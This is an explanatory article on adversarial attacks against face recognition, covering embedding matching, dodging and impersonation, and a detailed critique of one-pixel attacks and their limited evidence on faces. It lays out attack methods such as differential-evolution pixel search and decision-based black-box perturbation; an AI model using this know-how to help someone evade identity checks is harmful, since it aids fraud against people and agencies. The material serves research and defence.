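# Adversarial attacks on face recognition, from single-pixel changes to masks generated by GANs

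## How does a face recognition system decide, and what can an attacker change?

Face recognition automatically compares a face in a photograph or video frame with stored images of known people. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers, and licensing offices use it to catch people who apply for a second licence under another name. An adversarial attack deliberately alters a face image so that the system misjudges whose face it is, while a person still sees the same face. The alteration, called a perturbation, may change a single pixel or shift every pixel slightly. It may also come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one of which generates the pattern.

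Attacks of this kind are older than modern face recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces them to a theoretical paper from 1988 and work on spam filters from 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found an efficient way to compute such attacks against neural networks. Today's face recognition systems use convolutional neural networks, the type Szegedy's group fooled, and have the same weakness.

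### From photograph to score

When a border kiosk photographs a traveller, a detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists MTCNN and RetinaFace as the leading detectors. The software then locates landmarks, typically the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, scales and shifts the picture until they are in standard positions. The survey reports that this alignment raised the accuracy of one well-known network from 98.87% to 99.63%.

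The system then crops the face and resamples it to a fixed size. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses 112 by 112 pixels, so its network receives 12,544 pixels whatever the camera's resolution, or 37,632 numbers counting red, green and blue separately. A perturbation made on the original photograph has to survive this resampling, while one made on the finished crop does not.

The network turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace) that works like a set of coordinates. Training places images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) trains on three images at a time, two of one person and one of someone else. It penalises the network unless the two matching images are closer to each other than to the third by a set margin. ArcFace instead gives each person in the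 training set a central direction and adds a fixed penalty to the angle between each image and that person's centre. The network must therefore place the image closer to the centre than plain classification would require. Deng and colleagues measured the angles on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. On average, an image was 28 degrees from its own person's centre, and that centre was 67 degrees from the nearest other person's centre.

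To compare the traveller's photograph with the one on file, the system computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity score = cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score, cos θ, is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Schroff and colleagues used the squared distance between embeddings of length 1, which is an equivalent test because that distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ.

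The system declares a match if the score reaches the threshold, which the operator sets according to how many mistakes to tolerate. The usual measure is the false accept rate, the fraction of pairs of different people that pass. In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) calibrated ArcFace on every possible pair of photographs in LFW and found that a cosine threshold of 0.28 (an angle of about 74 degrees) gives a false accept rate of 0.1%. The set contains about 87.5 million pairs, nearly all of different people, so some 87,000 of those pairs score at least 0.28. This threshold is specific to ArcFace. Schroff and colleagues give a threshold for FaceNet, a squared distance of 1.1, that is equivalent to a cosine of 0.45.

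### One to one, one to many, and fixed lists

Unlocking a phone is verification: one new image, one enrolled image, one score, yes or no. Searching a watchlist is identification, in which the system compares the new image with everybody in a gallery and returns the closest. The embeddings are the same in both cases, but the errors add up differently. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, one search through a gallery with a single photograph of each of LFW's 5,749 people would turn up nearly six strangers on average, and a search through a million people about a thousand. The angles above tell the same story, at least roughly, since the networks may differ: the nearest stranger at 67 degrees is already inside the 74-degree limit. A large search therefore needs a much stricter threshold. On MegaFace, a gallery of a million images, Deng and colleagues measured verification at a false accept rate of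 one in a million; ArcFace still accepted 98.48% of genuine pairs, and it put the right person first in 98.35% of searches. (They got those figures after correcting wrong labels in the test set. Before the correction, identification stood at 81.03%.)

Some face recognition networks are classifiers with a fixed list of people. The last layer produces one number per person, the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network outputs the name with the highest probability. It assigns every face a name from its list, even the face of someone who isn't on it. An attacker can cause a misidentification by making any other name more probable than the right one.

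An open system stores embeddings instead of keeping a list of people in its network, so enrolling a new person means storing one more embedding. Border agencies and phone makers need this kind because they cannot know their users when they train the network. The two kinds are easy to confuse because ArcFace is first trained as a classifier. Deng and colleagues train it to sort 5.8 million images into 85,000 identities, then remove the classification layer and keep the part that produces embeddings.

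In an open system, the attacker must push a score across a threshold, because there is no fixed list of names to choose between. Deb and colleagues point out that earlier GAN attacks relied on softmax probabilities, which an open system does not compute. They also tested an attack designed for fixed-list classifiers, which warps the geometry of the face. The original version used a classifier trained on another collection of faces, so for a fairer comparison they trained one on LFW, the dataset they were testing on. Even so, the warped images evaded ArcFace in only 3.43% of comparisons. Deb and colleagues attribute this to the matchers' tolerance of warping, so the result does not isolate the effect of the fixed list, but it is a reason not to assume that an attack that fools a classifier will also fool a deployed system.

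### What dodging and impersonation do to the score

In an invented example, Anna's new photograph scores 0.65 against her own enrolled image and 0.05 against the enrolled image of Bella, a stranger. Using ArcFace's threshold of 0.28, the system correctly accepts the first pair and rejects the second.

Dodging, which some papers call obfuscation, means altering Anna's photograph until its score against Anna falls from 0.65 to below the 0.28 threshold, a drop of more than 0.37. Impersonation means altering it until its score against Bella rises from 0.05 to 0.28, an increase of 0.23. In verification, the altered image can still resemble Anna, because the system compares it only with Bella. In identification, it must also score higher against Bella than against anyone else in the gallery.

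Impersonation is much harder than dodging in practice, even though the distance to cover looks shorter on these numbers. When Deb and colleagues attacked ArcFace, their dodging images pushed 64.53% of genuine comparisons below the threshold, while their impersonation images lifted only 24.30% of comparisons above it, even though they had let the impersonation attack make larger changes. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, give the likely reason, which is that an attack has more options when any wrong answer will do. In a 512-dimensional space, many directions lead away from Anna's embedding, but only one leads straight to Bella's.

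Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, because Anna's score doesn't have to fall as far to drop below it. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a revision of NIST's identity guidelines that lowers the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A given network needs a higher threshold to meet the new limit.

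### Other ways to fool the same system

An adversarial image in the strict sense is a file with altered pixel values that enters the system either between the camera and the network or earlier, as an enrolment photograph. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds up a printed photograph, replays a video on a phone or wears a silicone mask of the target in front of the camera, where bystanders may well notice. The testing standard for such attacks, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017), covers only what takes place at the sensor. A deepfake is a realistic face made or altered by a generative model, and it is meant to convince people as well as machines that they are looking at somebody else. An adversarial image misleads only the network, and a human observer still recognises the person in it. The categories overlap, since an attacker can print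 a computed pattern and wear it.

The best-documented frauds used cruder methods that did not require computing a perturbation. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits. Later, a man used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the current NIST guidelines add requirements for detecting injection attacks, a digital method in which the attacker feeds an image into the system without presenting it to the camera.

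### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's architecture and all its parameters, and can calculate how altering any pixel would change the score. Deb and colleagues call this unrealistic against a deployed system. NIST studies it because it shows the worst case. A deployed system can still be exposed in this way, because Deng and colleagues published their trained ArcFace models, and anyone who deploys one unchanged gives every attacker white-box access.

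One option for a black-box attacker, who has no access to the network, is to send images to the system and observe its answers, which may be similarity scores or just "match" and "no match". A bare decision reveals less than a score, which makes the attack harder. NIST reports that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, though this figure is for image classifiers in general. That many queries is feasible against an online service that doesn't limit them, but not against most commercial face matchers, which, as Deb and colleagues note, allow only a few attempts.

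The other way is to compute the perturbation without using the target, on a surrogate model that the attacker does have. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on others. Transfer is never guaranteed, and according to NIST's summary of the research, it depends on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Deb and colleagues obtained the AdvFaces figures above this way, training their generator against FaceNet alone and then testing its images on ArcFace and three other matchers, two of them commercial. They call this "semi-whitebox" because it needs full access to some network during training and none to the target afterwards.

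### Measuring the change and the result

An attack's success is meaningful only alongside the size of the change it makes, because replacing Anna's photograph with Bella's would succeed every time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of size. L0 size is the number of pixels that differ, counting a colour pixel once even if all three of its colours change. L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ size is the largest single change.

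A four-pixel greyscale image shows how much they differ. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), its original pixel values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Change | New values | L0 | L2 | L∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, by 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Two pixels, by 0.3 each | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| All four, by 0.1 each | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

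The first change is the smallest by L0 and the largest by the other two measures. L2 is less intuitive at the size of a real crop. Shifting every pixel of a 112 by 112 greyscale image by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives an L2 size of 1.12, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1.00. Papers also use different scales. Carlini and Wagner measure pixel values from 0 to 1, Deb and colleagues from −1 to 1, and others from 0 to 255, as in ordinary image files, so readers need to convert sizes from different papers to the same scale before comparing them.

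Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures perfectly matches human perception. Face papers therefore often add SSIM, structural similarity, which compares two images *x* and *y* through their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σₓᵧ:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The factors with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. In the table, brightening all four pixels equally preserves the pattern and barely lowers the score, while the single large change destroys the pattern because the picture is so small. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, changing one pixel barely affects the score. Deb and colleagues prefer SSIM to plain pixel error because it tracks structure that people notice, but it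 is still a formula and cannot replace asking people whether they see a difference.

The attack success rate for dodging is the share of comparisons between an altered image and the same person's enrolled image that score below the threshold. Deb and colleagues computed their dodging rates over 484,514 comparisons. For impersonation, the rate is the share of comparisons between an altered image and the target's enrolled image that reach the threshold. Neither rate subtracts the errors the system makes without an attack. A dodging rate includes genuine pairs that would have failed anyway, and an impersonation rate at the 0.28 threshold would be about 0.1% even with unaltered photographs, because that share of strangers pass.

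## What happens when one pixel of an image is changed?

The smallest possible perturbation by L0 size changes a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that this is sometimes enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and researchers still use their method as the usual baseline. They tested it on pictures of animals, vehicles and other objects. There is much less evidence on faces, and most of it comes from one small experiment in which no single-pixel change made the classifier name the wrong person.

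### Searching for the right pixel

Most attacks may touch every pixel but must keep the total change small. Su and colleagues reversed the rule: their attack may touch only one pixel, but may change it as much as it likes. For an image *x* and a perturbation *e*, the attacker tries to

maximise f_target(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

Here f_target is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class the attacker wants, and ‖e‖₀ is the L0 size. If each pixel is an axis and the image is a point in that space, an ordinary attack searches a small ball around the point, while the one-pixel attack can move the point any distance but only along one axis.

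A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million possible colours for each, which makes some 17 billion different one-pixel changes. Nobody can try them all, and an attacker who cannot see inside the network cannot calculate which is best. Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a set of guesses and improves them by combining them with one another. It works like this:

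1. Each guess, or candidate, is a list of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates.
2. The program applies each candidate to a clean copy of the picture, runs the classifier and notes the probability of the target class. A higher probability means a better candidate.
3. For each of the 400 places in the set, the program makes a new candidate, called a child. It picks three existing candidates at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third.
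4. The child competes only with the candidate already in its place, its parent, and the better one stays.
5. The program repeats this for up to 100 rounds. In the later version of Su and colleagues' paper it stops early once the target class passes 90%.

In an invented example of step 3, the three candidates are (10, 20, 200, 50, 50), (14, 8, 100, 150, 60) and (10, 12, 60, 110, 100). Half the difference between the last two is (2, −2, 20, 20, −20). Adding that to the first gives (12, 18, 220, 70, 30), a pixel a short distance away with slightly more red. Early on, the candidates are scattered over the picture, so their differences are large and the search takes big steps. As they gather around promising pixels, the steps shrink automatically. Because each child can replace only its own parent, candidates in other parts of the picture survive for a while, and the search is less likely to settle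 on the first fairly good pixel it finds.

The search needs only the probabilities the network outputs, not its gradients or any knowledge of its design. Su and colleagues call this a semi-black-box attack because many real systems do not reveal even those probabilities. If a system returned only a name, the search could not tell a slightly better candidate from a slightly worse one.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. On the small pictures, it ran the classifier between 12,400 and 20,000 times per image on average, depending on the network. The altered pixel changed a lot, with its red, green and blue values moving by 123 to 145 on average, about half the full range of 0 to 255.

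### Results on small and large pictures

The small pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Su and colleagues trained three networks on it and attacked each one twice, once with images from the original test set and once with images from a version distributed by Kaggle, a data-science competition site.

| One-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
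|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, Kaggle images | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Any wrong class, original images | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| One chosen wrong class, Kaggle images | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| One chosen wrong class, original images | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Any wrong class, random pixels, Kaggle images | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

(The later version of the paper gives 71.66% in place of 72.85%.)

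The second row of results, for the original images, is a better guide to the one-pixel attack than the top row, for the Kaggle images, which people usually quote. Kaggle's organisers had blurred, rotated or clipped some of their images and added stray bad pixels to others, so the networks were less confident about them before the attack. Su and colleagues also included Kaggle images that a network had misclassified, and counted any change in the network's answer as a success. From the original set they used only images that the network classified correctly, and changing one pixel changed the answer for roughly a fifth to a third of them.

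Forcing the classifier to give a chosen wrong answer was far harder, just as impersonation is harder than dodging in face recognition. On the original images, it worked in at most 6% of attempts. Success also depended on the chosen class. The attack often made the classifier label cats as dogs but rarely as automobiles. There were exceptions, including a picture of a dog for which changing a single pixel could produce any of the other nine labels.

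The last row of the table gives the results of changing random pixels to random colours, without differential evolution. On two of the networks this still worked for more than 40% of the Kaggle images, so vulnerable pixels can't be rare for those networks. On VGG16, differential evolution succeeded four times as often as the random search. It is unclear how extensive the random search was, because Su and colleagues describe it as 100 tries per image but also give a budget of 80,000 evaluations.

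The attack succeeded less often on larger images. Su and colleagues took 150 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, resized them to 227 by 227 pixels and attacked AlexNet, a network design from 2012. Changing one pixel changed the network's answer for 24 photographs (16.04%), and the network gave its new answers an average probability of only 22.91%. Su and colleagues conclude that the attack generalises to large images, but 24 photographs are weak evidence for that, especially from a single network that classified only 57.26% of unaltered test images correctly. On the other hand, the test put the attack at a disadvantage, because the search had 50 times as many pixels to choose from as on CIFAR-10 but no more candidates or rounds.

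Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against the all-convolutional network on Kaggle images from 68.71% to 86.53%, and doubled the rate for a chosen class to 40.57%. Su and colleagues also compared their results on the original images with two earlier attacks on the same types of network. An attack by Nina Narodytska's group, which changed 33 pixels in Network in Network's images and 30 in VGG's, succeeded about 98% of the time on both. The fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small computed amount, succeeded 93.67% and 90.93% of the time respectively, compared with 35.20% and 31.40% for the one-pixel attack. In the caption to this comparison, Su and colleagues write that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", which is inconsistent with success rates below 50%.

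Changing one pixel can affect a convolutional network's output partly because each unit in the network responds to a patch of the image, called its receptive field, and each pixel belongs to many overlapping patches. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (2019) traces the altered pixel's influence from layer to layer and finds that it spreads until it affects a layer's entire output, in places by nearly as much as the largest values there. Attacks on neighboring pixels also tend to succeed, so the weakness lies in the receptive field rather than in one exact pixel.

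### Single pixels on faces

In *Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks in Facial Recognition Domain* (2020, revised 2021), Alparslan, Alparslan and colleagues tried single-pixel changes on faces. They used the Extended Yale Face Database B, which has 2,470 greyscale photographs, each 168 by 192 pixels, of 38 people under different lighting. For each person, they set aside one photograph lit from the front and trained on the remaining 64 or so.

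The researchers took Inception v3, a Google network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, and retrained it to choose which of the 38 people a photograph showed. It reached 82.5% accuracy on the training collection and correctly named the person in all 38 set-aside photographs. The researchers then attacked those photographs, counting any wrong name as a success.

In Attack A, their single-pixel attack, Alparslan and colleagues divided each photograph into 56 squares of 24 by 24 pixels. They picked one pixel at random in each square, changed its brightness by 128 (half the scale of 0 to 255), ran the classifier and restored the pixel. The attack then changes whichever of the 56 pixels most lowered the probability assigned to the right person. Attack B changes the best two of the 56 together. Attack C changes the best one, then tries 56 new pixels on the altered photograph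 and also changes the best of those. The paper lists C as a one-pixel attack, but it alters two pixels, and an example image in the paper shows both.

Attacks D, E and F change every pixel. Alparslan and colleagues first lightened or darkened the whole photograph, but by the time the classifier failed, the faces were often too washed out or too dark for a person to recognise. So they switched to a checkerboard pattern, adding a random amount to one pixel and subtracting another random amount from its neighbour. This method needs no queries to the classifier. Attack G applies D and then B.

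| Attack | What changes | Average cut in the right person's probability | Photographs misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best 1 of 56 pixels, by 128 | 16.2% | 0 of 38 |
| B | Best 2 of 56 pixels, by 128 | 25.7% | 1 of 38 (2.6%) |
| C | Best 1 of 56, then best 1 of 56 more, by 128 | 28.7% | 0 of 38 |
| D | Every pixel, by 30 to 60 | 65.9% | 17 of 38 (44.7%) |
| E | Every pixel, by 60 to 90 | 74.6% | 25 of 38 (65.8%) |
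| F | Every pixel, by 120 to 150 | 84.2% | 31 of 38 (81.6%) |
| G | D, then B | 72.0% | 23 of 38 (60.5%) |

The third column shows relative cuts in probability, and even a large cut can leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The classifier gave person 35 a probability of 0.625 on the unaltered photograph. A cut of 16.2% would lower that to 0.52, and since all 38 probabilities add up to 1, nobody else could then have more than 0.48. Attack C lowered this person's probability to 0.444 and Attack D to 0.344, but the classifier still gave the right name in both cases because the rest of the probability was spread over 37 other people. Only Attack F, which lowered it to 0.042, made the classifier name the wrong person for this photograph. Across the whole set, Attack C cut probabilities more than Attack B but caused no misidentifications, while Attack B caused one.

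Changing two extra pixels seems to matter more when a photograph is already damaged. It caused one error on clean photographs, but raised the number of errors from 17 to 23 when added to Attack D. Some of that increase may be luck, since D uses random amounts and repeating it would give different photographs. Attack E caused more errors than G just by making the checkerboard stronger.

### How much the face experiment can show

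Alparslan and colleagues ran a more limited attack than the one Su and colleagues had invented. They tried 56 of the 32,256 pixels in each photograph, or 0.17%, and only one size of change. Su and colleagues' attack used differential evolution to run at least 200 times as many trials on pictures with far fewer pixels, and adjusted the colour as well as the position. Alparslan and colleagues expect a fuller search to do substantially better. They stopped at 56 pixels to save time, since Attack C alone, with 112 trials per photograph, took a few hours for the 38 images.

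The sample is also small, with one photograph per person. Even if the true success rate were several per cent, 38 attempts would often produce zero errors; the 95% upper limit is about 8%. The photographs were easy to classify, since they were evenly lit and had all been classified correctly beforehand. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was much lower in tests restricted to cleaner, correctly classified images, so the choice of photographs probably made the face classifier look more robust than it would on a dim or blurred picture.

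The attacks that change every pixel are also much larger overall than the one-pixel attack, so comparing them does not show the effect of spreading a change out. Alparslan and colleagues label D, E and F by L2 size, but the ranges they give are changes per pixel. The actual L2 size of Attack A is 128. Attack D's is about 8,200 and Attack F's about 24,000, assuming that no pixel reaches the limit of black or white. Attack F changes every pixel by roughly as much as Attack A changes one. The results are visibly grainy. Alparslan and colleagues found every face still recognisable, but they report no test with other viewers.

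The checkerboard is a simple pattern that takes no account of the face or the network, so its success is stronger evidence of how badly this classifier coped with noise than of what a computed perturbation could do. The effect varied a great deal from person to person. Five of the 38 photographs resisted checkerboard changes of more than 120 per pixel, and Attack D had almost no effect on two people. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that these people belonged to minorities within the database, and that attacks tended to succeed more when the area around the eyes was larger, but both suggestions are guesses based on a handful of faces.

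The fast gradient sign method lowered the right person's probability less than the other attacks did when the changes were computed on a different model from the one under attack. The changes did not transfer well between the two models. With full knowledge of the target model, the same method produced nearly unchanged photographs that the classifier got wrong.

The experiment's most important gap is that it did not use embeddings. A 16.2% cut in a classifier's probability cannot be converted into a change in a similarity score, so dodging an open system might be harder or easier than it was here. Alparslan and colleagues also did not attempt impersonation.

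### Has one pixel deceived a face recognition system?

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks and defences in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. Much of the progress they describe is in speed. OPPSLA, which writes small programs that choose the pixel, needs about a third as many queries as differential evolution. RISOPA, which follows the direction in which the classifier's confidence changes, is 57 times faster with comparable success. The review also covers an attack on tissue images, in which changing one pixel hid dividing cells from a cancer-detection network with 91% success. Morshed and colleagues caution against ranking methods by such figures, because the studies used different images, networks and rules.

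The review's introduction also says that minimal changes have deceived biometric authentication and exposed weaknesses in face recognition. If true, this would go well beyond what Alparslan and colleagues found. Where it makes the claim, the review doesn't give a success rate or say which system was deceived or how many pixels were changed. It cites only *ExplAInable Pixels* by Keppel, Liebers and colleagues (2022). That paper's subtitle describes an investigation of one-pixel attacks on deep learning models with explanatory visualisations, and doesn't mention faces. The paper is also missing from the review's table of the networks and attacks that researchers have tested. The citation doesn't establish that anyone has fooled a face recognition system by changing one pixel.

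The review also reports that another search method, particle swarm optimisation, halved the computing time in "facial recognition tasks". The underlying study attacked facial *expression* recognition, in which a network classifies faces into a few categories, such as happy or angry, without identifying the person. The attack first groups neighbouring pixels into small regions and then searches within them. It succeeded on up to 77% of images in one collection of posed expressions and on as few as 26% elsewhere, and failed outside certain critical regions of the face. *Adv-Triplet Loss for Sparse Attack on Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) also attacks expression recognition by changing only a few pixels. Identity networks learn to ignore differences in expression, since the same person can frown or look neutral, so an attack's success against one kind of network is little evidence that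 it would work against the other.

Morshed and colleagues rate biometrics among the uses most vulnerable to one-pixel attacks, on what they consider moderate evidence, and argue that pixels around facial landmarks are sensitive. Alparslan and colleagues looked for such a pattern in their own results and found no part of the face where single pixels consistently mattered more. They tried only 56 random pixels per photograph, so they could easily have missed a pattern, but their experiment doesn't support the rating. Elsewhere in their review, Morshed and colleagues treat the one-pixel attack chiefly as a way to probe networks, with limited practical use as a threat. Vakhshiteh and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on face recognition, describe it among the general methods for attacking neural networks.

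Alparslan and colleagues' test on 38 photographs thus appears to be the only published measurement of how changing one pixel affects recognition of a face's identity. A stronger test would not be hard to design. Differential evolution needs only a number to optimize, and an open system's similarity score would work as well as a probability. But no one seems to have published a one-pixel search against a system that compares embeddings.

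## Why does one pixel do so little against face recognition?

When Alparslan and colleagues changed one pixel in each of 38 face photographs, their classifier still named every person correctly. This is largely because one pixel is a tiny part of a face crop, and even the largest possible change to it seldom makes up for its size. The way systems prepare images may also protect them. Tests on faces give less support to explanations based on how systems decide and how developers train them. The search method may also be partly responsible, since failing to find the right pixel produces the same result as attacking a robust network.

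### The arithmetic of a single pixel

A pixel's sensitivity is how much the similarity score shifts when the pixel's value rises by one. For small changes, the total shift is roughly the sum of each pixel's sensitivity times its change:

shift in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N

Here g is a pixel's sensitivity, δ its change and N the number of pixels. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose the direction of every change so that all the terms push the score the same way. Moving every pixel by 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 then shifts the score by 8G, where G is the sum of all the sensitivities, ignoring their signs. Moving only pixel k, but by the full 255, shifts it by 255|g_k|. The whole-image change therefore does this many times as much as the single pixel:

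8G / (255|g_k|)

If all pixels are equally sensitive, G is N times |g_k| and the ratio is 8N/255. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 pixels, so changing them all by 8 changes the score about 394 times as much as changing one by 255. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the ratio is only about 32. In the invented example of Anna, dodging required her score to fall by 0.37. If changing every pixel by 8 on the face crop just achieved that, changing one average pixel by 255 would lower her score by about 0.001. The ratio is the same for colour images, because both attacks then change three values per pixel.

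Real pixels are not equally sensitive. One pixel has more effect than the whole-image change if 255|g_k| is greater than 8G, which means it accounts for more than 8/255, or about 3.1%, of the total sensitivity. This share is the same for every image size but is harder to reach in a larger image. The pixel must be 394 times as sensitive as the average one in the face crop, and 32 times in the small picture. Most pixels also can't change by 255, because only a black or white one can change that much. A mid-grey pixel can change by about 128, which doubles the required share to 6.3%.

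*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of estimate to choose which pixels to attack first. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a change of 255 is large. The units in a network switch on and off as their inputs vary, so a sensitivity measured at the pixel's original value may not hold after a large change. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* gives three examples of failed attacks on a network trained on CIFAR-10. In one, the pixel's influence faded almost completely by the last layer. In another, it spread strongly and lowered the classifier's confidence from 99% to 52%. In the third, it spread in much the same way, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

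The estimate for the whole-image attack also fails when the shift is large, because a cosine cannot fall below −1. So 394 is only a rough measure of the disadvantage, which could differ for a particular photograph.

### How much change a face network needs

A single-pixel change only has to move the score across the threshold, even if a whole-image attack would move it further. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) measured how small a change can be enough in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They attacked three networks that produce embeddings (SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace) using photographs from LFW, and saw only the system's final decision. Their search starts from an image that already produces the wrong decision, which is random noise for dodging or a photograph of the target for impersonation. It then moves this image towards the original photograph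 in small, partly random steps, and keeps a step only if the image gets closer and the decision stays wrong.

The table shows the average squared difference that remained after 100,000 queries per image, in millionths, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Network | Verification, dodging | Verification, impersonation | Identification, dodging | Identification, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
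| SphereFace | 13 | 12 | 9.9 | 23 |
| CosFace | 11 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 15 |
| ArcFace | 16 | 12 | 16 | 26 |

Turning one pixel of the same crop from black to white gives 80 on this scale, five times the change needed to dodge ArcFace in verification. One pixel can therefore supply more than enough total change, but it has little effect because the change is all in one place. If the score is equally sensitive to every pixel, a change spread over N pixels shifts it √N times as much as a single-pixel change of the same L2 size. For a face crop, √N is 112.

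These measurements also suggest that the 3.1% threshold is too high. An average squared change of 16 millionths corresponds to moving each value by about 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, not 8. With a change of 1, the calculation gives a lower threshold: one pixel needs about 0.4% of the sensitivity, or 50 times the average. This figure is rough because it assumes that the search spread its changes evenly over equally sensitive pixels.

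Dong and colleagues did not measure whether any pixel in a face crop is that sensitive, but one of their side experiments is weak evidence that sensitivity is fairly evenly spread. In a shorter run, they compared a search that favoured the parts of the image that had helped before with one that chose parts evenly. Favouring those parts reduced the squared change needed to dodge ArcFace by only 13%. But the run used only 10,000 queries for the crop's 37,632 values and changed many values at once, so it could easily have missed one exceptional pixel.

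### Does image size matter in practice?

A single pixel makes up less of a larger image, so changing it should matter less. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, found this pattern with pictures of objects. They changed randomly chosen pixels one at a time and counted how many were "critical", meaning that changing that pixel alone made the classifier wrong. At their strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 pictures were critical. They found fewer in the larger STL-10 pictures (96 by 96 pixels), and for ImageNet photographs (224 by 224 pixels) they changed 50 pixels at once instead.

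Many of these changes pushed pixels beyond black or white, to values that no ordinary image file can hold, so the 80% greatly overstates what a real attacker could do. Factors other than image size also mattered. Critical pixels were less common in MNIST than in CIFAR-10, even though MNIST's images of handwritten digits are smaller. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attributed this to the large empty background around each digit.

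Writers often use the results of Su and colleagues to illustrate the effect of image size. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), for example, compares their 67.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 16.04% on ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 figure comes from the partly damaged Kaggle images, and the drop is much smaller if the results for the clean originals are used instead.

Results with a few more pixels suggest that the number an attack must change does not grow in proportion to image size. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier attack, BruSLe, that changes a fixed number of pixels. Changing 10 pixels, about 1% of the picture, fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 98.7% of images. Changing 50 pixels, or 0.1%, fooled an ImageNet classifier on 98.0% of images. If pixels were equally sensitive, one would expect the larger images to need about 1% as well, or roughly 490 pixels. The two classifiers differ in more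 than image size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that changing a small share of a large image can be enough.

None of these experiments used faces. A face crop has 12 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture and a quarter as many as one of the ImageNet photographs.

### What preparation does to a single pixel

If the attacker alters the original photograph, the change has to survive alignment and resizing. Suppose a face fills 448 by 448 pixels and the system shrinks it to 112 by 112. If the software averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels, a change of 255 in one pixel becomes a change of about 16 in the crop. Some software instead blends only the four pixels nearest to each sampling point and ignores the other 12 in each block. The altered pixel then has a 75% chance of being lost, and otherwise arrives at about a quarter of its strength.

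Resizing helps the attacker when the face is small. Enlarging a face from 56 by 56 pixels to 112 by 112, for example, spreads the altered pixel over several pixels of the crop and roughly quadruples the total change.

Rotating the face, or shifting it by a fraction of a pixel, moves the change or divides it among neighbouring pixels. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* tested the effect of moving the change by taking successful attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and altering a neighbouring pixel instead. The attack still worked in 33.1% of cases on one network and 31.3% on the other. It worked in only 4.9% and 3.1% when the pixel was chosen at random from the whole picture. The equivalent figures for faces are unknown.

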